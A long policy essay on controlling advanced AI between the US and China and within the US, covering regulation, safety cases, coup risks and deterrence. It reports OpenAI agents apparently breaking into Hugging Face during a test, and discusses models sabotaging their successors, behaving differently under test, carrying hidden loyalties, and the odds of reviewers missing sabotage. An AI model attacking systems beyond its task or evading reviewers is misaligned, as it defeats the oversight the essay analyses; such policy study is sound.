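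In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. After the Soviet Union had collapsed, Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

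Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their sites in 1991. The two sides faced a trust dilemma, and the convention gave neither a way to check what the other was doing.

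The two powers kept competing in nuclear and conventional weapons throughout the ban. More than 180 countries now belong to the convention, and the United States did destroy its stocks. But in 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could make the same objection to inspections.

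### The American and Chinese AI talks of 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed holding official AI talks but did not formalise the idea. On 20 September, shortly after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a dialogue existed and that he had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless.

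The two presidents confirmed both the dialogue and the alert channel at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, followed by another in November, and neither mentions limits. According to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

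Bessent has suggested a more ambitious agenda. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted them to show how countries can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

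The alert channel is the most concrete result so far, but its rules are unclear. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

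Even if the channel had existed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could not have identified the culprit for about nine days, because OpenAI itself didn't know. After that, an honest warning would have told Beijing what American agents could do and how badly their developer had contained them. Governments have withheld warnings that would have revealed less. In 1979 a truthful Soviet warning about Sverdlovsk would have revealed that Moscow was breaking a treaty. An AI warning today would not admit a treaty violation, since no treaty forbids building the systems, so in this respect the channel may work better without a ban.

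Both governments would also depend on companies to tell them promptly about incidents. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the channel's weaknesses. These are reasons to start with small incidents and regular contact. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

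Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, but the Chinese account differs from his.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Bessent's television interview | The foreign ministry and Xinhua, the state news agency |
| What happened | The presidents agreed on a rule | Xi said what the two countries should do |
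| What it covers | Military decisions, and "major military actions" in particular | AI in general |
| What it requires | People must take part, and AI must not act autonomously | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The Chinese wording, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is consistent with Bessent's version but broader, since "human control" could cover a civilian laboratory that loses control of its system. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in September, so his remark in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new commitment.

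Trump partly supported Bessent's version by telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". However, no written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that in its summary of the meeting. The understanding Bessent described covers many more operations than this earlier agreement, but it is harder to hold the two governments to it without a written statement.

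Even his own words leave the scope uncertain, because he said that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major" actions. A drone that chooses one target on its own might break the first rule but not the second. Neither rule specifies who must decide or who could overrule that person, so the understanding leaves most of the question of command open.

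Little seems to have happened since. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump and Xi should have another chance to put the understanding in writing in mid-December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

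### Does the agreement have "nothing to do with competition"?

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI and still win the race. He replied that these were two very different matters. The United States "must stay ahead" in the race, he said, but agreeing that no major operation should begin without a person involved had "nothing to do with competition" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

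He is largely right about the laboratories, because a rule that a general must approve an attack doesn't slow a training run in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and neither country gives up chips, researchers or customers by accepting it. Both leaders also have a selfish reason to follow the rule, since a system that could start a war on its own would take that decision away from them.

But the rule does affect military competition, because human approval takes time. A commander with ten minutes' warning of an attack can wait two minutes for approval with little disadvantage. If the attack is over in thirty seconds, a side that waits may lose to one that has dropped the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new Autonomous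 Warfare Command to expand American military AI and drones. Neither step breaks the understanding, but both could increase the military disadvantage of keeping it.

An army could also follow the rule in name only. A commander who receives a hundred recommendations an hour has 36 seconds for each, and Liao warns that under wartime pressure commanders could come to rely on the machine. Centrum.cz asks whether it would be enough to approve a whole operation, or whether a person must confirm each strike. Outsiders could not easily tell which of these an army was doing. A software update could also remove the human step altogether, and satellites could not detect the change.

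Limits on use have nevertheless survived alongside fierce competition. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries go on making them. Britain and Germany stockpiled large amounts of poison gas in the Second World War but never used it on each other's armies, partly because each expected the other to reply in kind. Italy had also joined the protocol, but it used gas in Ethiopia against an army that could not respond with gas of its own. A limit on use may therefore depend on some balance of strength, so Bessent's separation could become harder to maintain if one country got as far ahead as he would like.

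A limit on development is much harder to reconcile with a race than a limit on use. Under a limit on use, each side keeps its weapons and can respond at once to a violation, and an attack is difficult to hide. But a country that complies with a limit on development gives up progress every day, while its rival can cheat in secret. If each advance speeds up the next, the country that complied may never catch up. A government might therefore readily promise not to let AI launch its missiles but refuse to promise not to train a more capable model, even if it thought the second promise more important for safety.

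Loss of control can occur during development, before anyone decides to use the system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The attack involved no military operation and needed no general's approval, so the Shenzhen rule would not have applied. In the same interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He may have meant attacks by criminals and spies, but as a general claim it is wrong, and the attack by OpenAI's agents is the counterexample that matters most for control.

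His claim therefore holds for the limit he described, but controlling superintelligence would require much more than that limit. A rule about when a training run must stop would directly conflict with the goal "We must stay ahead."

Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Tests delay a release, so a country could lose customers if it were the only one to require them, but it would lose far fewer if its main rival required them too. Sharing test methods needn't reveal how to build a better model. But tests before release would miss systems that a company uses only internally.

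The AI talks also depend on the wider rivalry. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent leads the American side, and his department helped write the chip rule of 16 November, which two Chinese ministries opposed. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI talks might end if the truce collapsed.

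Something similar has happened to military talks. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Both countries still needed to avoid collisions during those twenty months, probably more than when relations were better. An alert channel that closes during a dispute would be unavailable when misunderstandings are most likely.

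### AI compared with missiles and germs

AI has more in common with biology than with missiles, and some of its features are worse than either.

| | Intermediate-range missiles | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat has to hide | Missiles, launchers and crews | Germ cultures and their purpose | Weights, methods and the work a data centre is doing |
| What outsiders can see | Factories, bases and flight tests | Little, since ordinary laboratories use similar equipment | Large data centres, but not what runs in them |
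| Peaceful uses | Almost none | Shared with vaccines and medicine | Most industries |
| Who develops it | Governments and their contractors | Governments, with knowledge from universities and companies | Mostly private companies |
| Effect of a small violation | Slight | Possibly serious, since germs multiply | Possibly decisive, if a breakthrough compounds |
| Danger when nobody decides to use it | An accident at one site | A leak, which may spread | A system that acts against its developer's wishes |

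How thorough verification must be depends most on what a small violation could achieve. The INF Treaty could tolerate imperfect inspections because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. If the dominance doctrine is right, one hidden project could change everything, and inspections as good as those at Votkinsk might not be enough. If rivals can copy most advances within months, a hidden project would gain its owner much less, and moderately good inspections might be enough. How strict an agreement must be therefore depends on the same uncertain forecast as the decision whether to race.

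Private ownership also makes an AI agreement harder. Reagan and Gorbachev could order their armed forces to destroy their own missiles. An American president who promised to limit AI training would need power over the companies that do it, and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Some lessons still apply to AI. The INF negotiators chose to limit something large and visible rather than knowledge. The nearest equivalents in AI are chips and data centres, which is why most proposals for an AI treaty start there. The Soviet germ programme shows how much a government can hide when nobody checks that it is obeying a ban, and that insiders may reveal what satellites can't. Protection for employees who report violations could be an easy addition to any agreement, although a laboratory that automates its research will have fewer employees to report them.

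The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that China would probably reject an American offer to share test methods if it had to accept a permanent shortage of chips in return. China objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946. It is short of computing power, as the Soviet Union was short of uranium. If spies, departing staff and published research are already carrying American methods to China, an offer of knowledge would again give the other side little reason to agree.

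## What control would require within one country

If Trump and Xi agreed to limit AI training, each would still have to make the companies in his own country comply. A government needs much the same powers even without an agreement, because a developer with no foreign rival can still lose control of a system.

Take the laboratory that has found a way to automate most AI research. It now wants to let its AI systems run the experiments and train their own successors. For people to stay in control through that step, five things need to be in place:

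1. Somebody outside the company knows what it is training and what it uses its models for internally.
2. The company produces evidence that the step is safe before taking it. Afterwards, a flaw may already have passed into the next generation.
3. Someone has the power to refuse permission or stop the work, and can use it within days.
4. The company keeps the resulting weights and methods secure, since a thief would ignore all these rules.
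5. Other people can check and overrule whoever directs the systems. They can also check the official who can stop the work, who might otherwise use that power to take it over.

None of these is much use alone, because a regulator can stop a training run only if it knows about the run in time and has the authority to intervene.

### What six companies promised the president

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest thing the United States has to a national standard. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms, which set out four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and ensure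 that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works, as does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives all the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

The accord covers training as well as finished products, which is a strength. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A team whose only job was to check OpenAI's monitoring might have helped it find out sooner.

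But the reports go to each company's own board. The companies didn't promise to send them to the government or to stop a training run if an auditor found something wrong, and nobody outside the companies gained the power to halt a model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

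The board committee is useful only if directors can resist pressure. The board of Nvidia, one of the six signatories, came under pressure in November, though not over safety. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues recount that it reversed its position within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Directors might also give way if the president wanted a training run to continue.

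The government has other tools. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 4 October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI and report on its risks and opportunities by 1 February 2027. Officials also used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable, but those controls govern who may access a technology, so they are a poor way to stop an American company from training a model.

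### Laws, and bills that may become laws

Several states have gone further than the accord. Crowell & Moring describes state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California has since enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, the subject of its SB 813 and AB 1405. This process fills a gap in the accord, which lets each company decide which auditors are qualified.

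State laws of this kind mainly require disclosure. A company that published an honest plan and followed it could begin fully automated research without asking anyone's permission.

The EU's AI Act is stronger. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which may be well before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict or recall models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the Act still doesn't cover a model that a company builds in California and never offers in Europe.

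Of the proposals so far, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to meeting the five requirements. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Its duties grow with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Those that have spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. Both tiers also have revenue tests. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

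The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime. For a company spending $10 billion over three years, or about $9 million a day, the fine could roughly double its costs.

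This is a real power to stop a project, and the bill puts sensible limits on it. But the Secretary would have to show that catastrophe was imminent, which may be impossible until very late in a project that speeds itself up. The Secretary also runs the programme that promotes American AI exports.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that it covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might therefore not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, which began in a test of an unreleased model. It also would not cover the laboratory in the example.

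| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Internal monitoring, outside evaluation, reports to the board | The company |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice of large training runs, testing, security, incident reports | European Commission, on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No regulator |
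| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in autumn 2026 | Validation of AI auditors | No regulator |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | No regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | No such power among the duties Crowell & Moring lists |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee; under revision | Audits, licensed verifiers, reports on internal use | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
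| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | A working shutdown mechanism, incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |

The AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all cover the security of model weights, but none specifies the kind of attacker a developer must be able to defeat. None of the measures in the table settles who may direct a very powerful system.

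The bill to ban superintelligence would go much further. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research. If meeting this criterion alone were enough, the bill would cover models Anthropic already uses.

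Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a safety law needs either Trump's consent or the support of many Republicans. His administration has mostly tried to prevent compulsory rules. In February it called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has also set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

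### A safety case for automated research

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making a safety case a condition for training. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use or training run. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the operator, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders put it on the regulator.

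In the example, the team that runs the automated research would write the case, because nobody else understands the set-up well enough. A named executive would sign it. The main claim might be that, for the next three months, the AI systems can run experiments and train a successor without people losing control of the systems or the successor.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to support such a claim. A developer can argue that its systems are incapable of causing a disaster, that its safeguards would stop them if they tried, or that they can be trusted not to try. The first argument would probably fail, because a system that can do most AI research can probably also sabotage it. Trustworthiness is also difficult to establish, since a system may behave well because it recognises a test. The case would therefore rest mostly on the safeguards. The laboratory would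 assume that its systems would try to sabotage the successor, and would have to show that people would catch them.

To test this, one team could instruct a copy of the model to slip flaws into experiments while another team tries to find them. Suppose building a hidden fault into the successor takes 50 altered experiments, and reviewers check a random sample of all experiments. The table gives the chance that they miss all 50.

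| Share of experiments checked | If reviewers recognise every altered experiment they see | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 36% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 78% |

If automation made research ten times faster and the laboratory hired no more reviewers, the share of experiments they checked would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent. The chance of missing the sabotage would rise from 0.5 percent to 61 percent, even though the systems were no more hostile. A good safety case would therefore set a maximum number of experiments per reviewer and expire if the laboratory exceeded that number. Sabotage that needed only five altered experiments would go undetected more than half the time even if reviewers checked 10 percent. AI monitors could check everything, but then the laboratory would have to show that the monitors don't share the faults of the systems they monitor.

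Reviewers from outside the company would try to break the argument, and a regulator would decide whether to accept it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the reviewer would be a licensed verifier whom the developer hires, which creates a conflict of interest. The Act addresses part of this conflict well, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

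The case should fail if the attacking team gets more sabotage through than the laboratory claimed was possible, or if the model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. It should also fail if the laboratory can't shut everything down and restore the previous version within a set time, can't secure the method against a foreign spy agency, or can't say who is allowed to change the systems' instructions. The run would then not start until the laboratory had fixed the problem.

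Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's test for verifiers is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this test would allow a system with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives, if it were expected to save 20,000. A developer could also try to count a lead over China as a benefit, in which case a closer race would justify more risk.

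Safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the fire hazard. An AI company racing towards a release would be tempted to make the same mistake. For superintelligence, nobody knows what evidence would be good enough, so requiring a sound safety case might amount to a ban until somebody finds out.

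### Who gives the orders

Even a perfect safety case would not settle who should command the AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize power, because they would no longer need soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse to help.

A head of government or a chief executive might replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone might also train a secret loyalty into a model that otherwise behaved normally. At an AI laboratory, one or two senior people might do this to the first automated researchers, which could pass the loyalty on to successors that ministries and armies later bought. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

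Better behavioural control doesn't help against openly loyal systems. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities. For the laboratory, this would mean that no single person could change the systems' standing instructions, and that auditors who don't report to the chief executive could read a full record of his orders.

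Nobody has attempted such a coup, and today's systems couldn't replace an army, so the argument is speculative. If five companies have systems of about the same quality, a plotter at one of them would have to contend with the other four. Competition therefore provides some protection against the abuse of command, though that protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead. Competition also leaves each company less time to make its systems safe.

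The American bills mostly guard against companies. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The exclusion is reasonable for ordinary military work, but if a president misused a company's systems, people would be arguing about whether the order was lawful. Courts and time limits would restrain a Secretary of Commerce who wrongly stopped a project, but they would do little about one who let a dangerous project continue because the president wanted it.

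### One national project?

Some people think that the government should develop superintelligence itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of research into how it could do so, including interviews with more than 100 specialists, among them laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Since American agencies don't spy on American companies, they argue, the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. Their evidence is hard to check because much of it comes from anonymous insiders and parts of the published text are redacted. Still, a single project could have secure buildings, vetted staff and protected data centres from the start. It would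 also end the race between American companies and give one authority the power to stop development.

Such a project might not be slower or more careful. Harris and Harris want it to weigh what current control methods can do, but also to move fast and to disrupt similar projects abroad. They say that a large fraction of researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, so strict vetting could exclude many of the people best able to find the project's mistakes.

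The biggest difficulty is ensuring that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. Harris and Harris call for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" to prevent this. But in the American nuclear system, the president alone can order a launch. The requirement that two people act together to launch a missile protects the country from a rogue officer much better than from a rogue president.

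Secrecy would make it harder for anyone else to object. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led an investigation into wasteful military spending and began asking about the factories making material for the atomic bomb. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. He learned what the factories were for only when he became president. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the laboratories would probably be a mistake, mainly because of the power it would concentrate. They think the effect on racing is unclear, since a merger would end competition at home but might intensify competition with China.

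Their view looks right unless a decisive breakthrough is both close and easy to steal. A government could build protected data centres and require several companies to do their most dangerous work there, under the same rules. That would provide much of the security without a single commander.

### What a common rule costs

Sacks and others object that rules of this kind would mean losing the race, but the objection is weak when applied to competition among American companies. A law that punishes companies for not holding back gives each company in a trust dilemma a good reason to trust the others. If every company had to wait 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors, their ranking would stay roughly the same. The main loser would be a company that had planned to catch up by skipping precautions.

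Companies have a stronger complaint about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warns that differing state laws burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. However, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA's economist assumes (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so we can learn little from it about a rule for a few companies' largest training runs.

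A national law could set a floor, meaning minimum rules that states may exceed, or a ceiling that stops them from going further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month. A floor would leave companies with some of the differences between state rules that they dislike, while a ceiling would make the whole country depend on Congress to update the rules in time. In Keith's report, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia says "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposed limit on state action.

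A developer that waits loses time relative to foreign companies. It can still do research with its previous model during the wait, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. A 90-day wait therefore sets its research back by 90 × (1 − 1/speed-up) days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 15 days |
| 2 times | 45 days |
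| 10 times | 81 days |

The rule would set a developer back only slightly while each new model helps a little, but much more near a key breakthrough, when the extra time would also be most valuable for safety. With a lead of eight months, an American developer could wait 90 days and start automated research about five months before its foreign rival. With the 93-day lead on Raschka's index, it would start three days before. These figures assume the rival makes its own discoveries. A rival that depends on copying American products would also have to wait longer for something to copy.

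So a government can require a delay of weeks, and perhaps a few months, without giving up the lead. The delay of a year or two that Amodei wants would preserve the lead only if foreign developers slowed down too.

### When companies agree to slow down

Competition law is an obstacle to American companies agreeing among themselves to wait, which might otherwise avoid the need for legislation. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his call for pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

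In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society claimed that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between AI companies to delay new models for safety could face the same objection, however good their reasons.

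The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement exists. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, but endorsing a proposal isn't making a deal, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Companies probably also face less legal risk when they share test methods or warnings about incidents, because this doesn't limit what any of them may sell. A joint promise to stop training at an agreed danger sign would be much riskier, although this kind of promise would help most in a trust dilemma.

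Trump's signature on the White House accord probably doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits either. They promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse an agreement among oil companies to raise prices. Amodei has asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs like these four could still sue unless Congress changed the law. Congress would have reason to keep any exemption narrow, since companies could use safety meetings to fix prices or shut out new competitors.

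A legal requirement to wait would avoid most of these problems, because a company that obeys it doesn't need an agreement with anyone. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a 90-day wait, even if agreeing on one privately would be illegal.

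## What control would require between rivals

A law that makes developers in California wait doesn't apply to developers in Hangzhou. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, a developer in a third country might need a couple of years to catch up. A longer delay requires some way of holding other states back.

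Control between rivals could rely on a threat, or on an agreement to halt, to move at the same pace, or to do the dangerous work together. Each option leaves rivals free to compete in some ways, and each depends on how well they can see what the others are doing.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals already restrain one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It is supposed to work like this:

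1. A state learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. It feels threatened whether the rival would control the system or lose control of it.
2. It tries covert sabotage first, such as hacking that quietly spoils a training run.
3. If that fails, it attacks the data centres openly, perhaps in the end with missiles.
4. Every state expects the others to do this, so none of them tries to get far ahead.

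States can continue almost all ordinary competition, including over chips, exports, commercial models and even military drones, and are only required not to bid for monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to compete in all of these areas.

The threat is credible only if states can recognise such a bid in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, because spies who watch chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms. The discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of a later plan, compares the problem with detecting a nuclear attack. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a warning about superintelligence would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Even Anthropic and METR disagree about when AI crossed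 Anthropic's threshold for speeding up research. A foreign intelligence service would have less evidence than they do, and the consequences of a mistake would be more serious.

Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames a software fault, but it can't deter a state that doesn't notice it. A victim that does notice may blame the wrong country, as players did in RAND's exercises. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had disabled its own systems. An attack might also come too late. Missiles can destroy chips, but the laboratory may have already copied the weights elsewhere, and its researchers will remember the method.

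A defender of deterrence can answer that deterrence has never required certainty. A government planning a secret crash programme can't be sure that its rivals won't find out, and information leaks from laboratories. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory, Beijing would probably notice such a programme. But better security would weaken deterrence, because a rival that couldn't see inside a laboratory would have to guess what it was doing. A laboratory that reached the highest of RAND's security levels would protect its breakthrough very well, but its secrecy would make rivals very nervous.

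Sabotage also does little for behavioural control. It might stop a reckless project that rivals had noticed, but a laboratory could just as easily lose control of a system that nobody abroad thought worth attacking.

### Halting by treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained an early draft of a treaty to cap the computing power used in training. The draft borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a much more detailed draft, with rules that depend on how many operations a training run uses.

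| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars |
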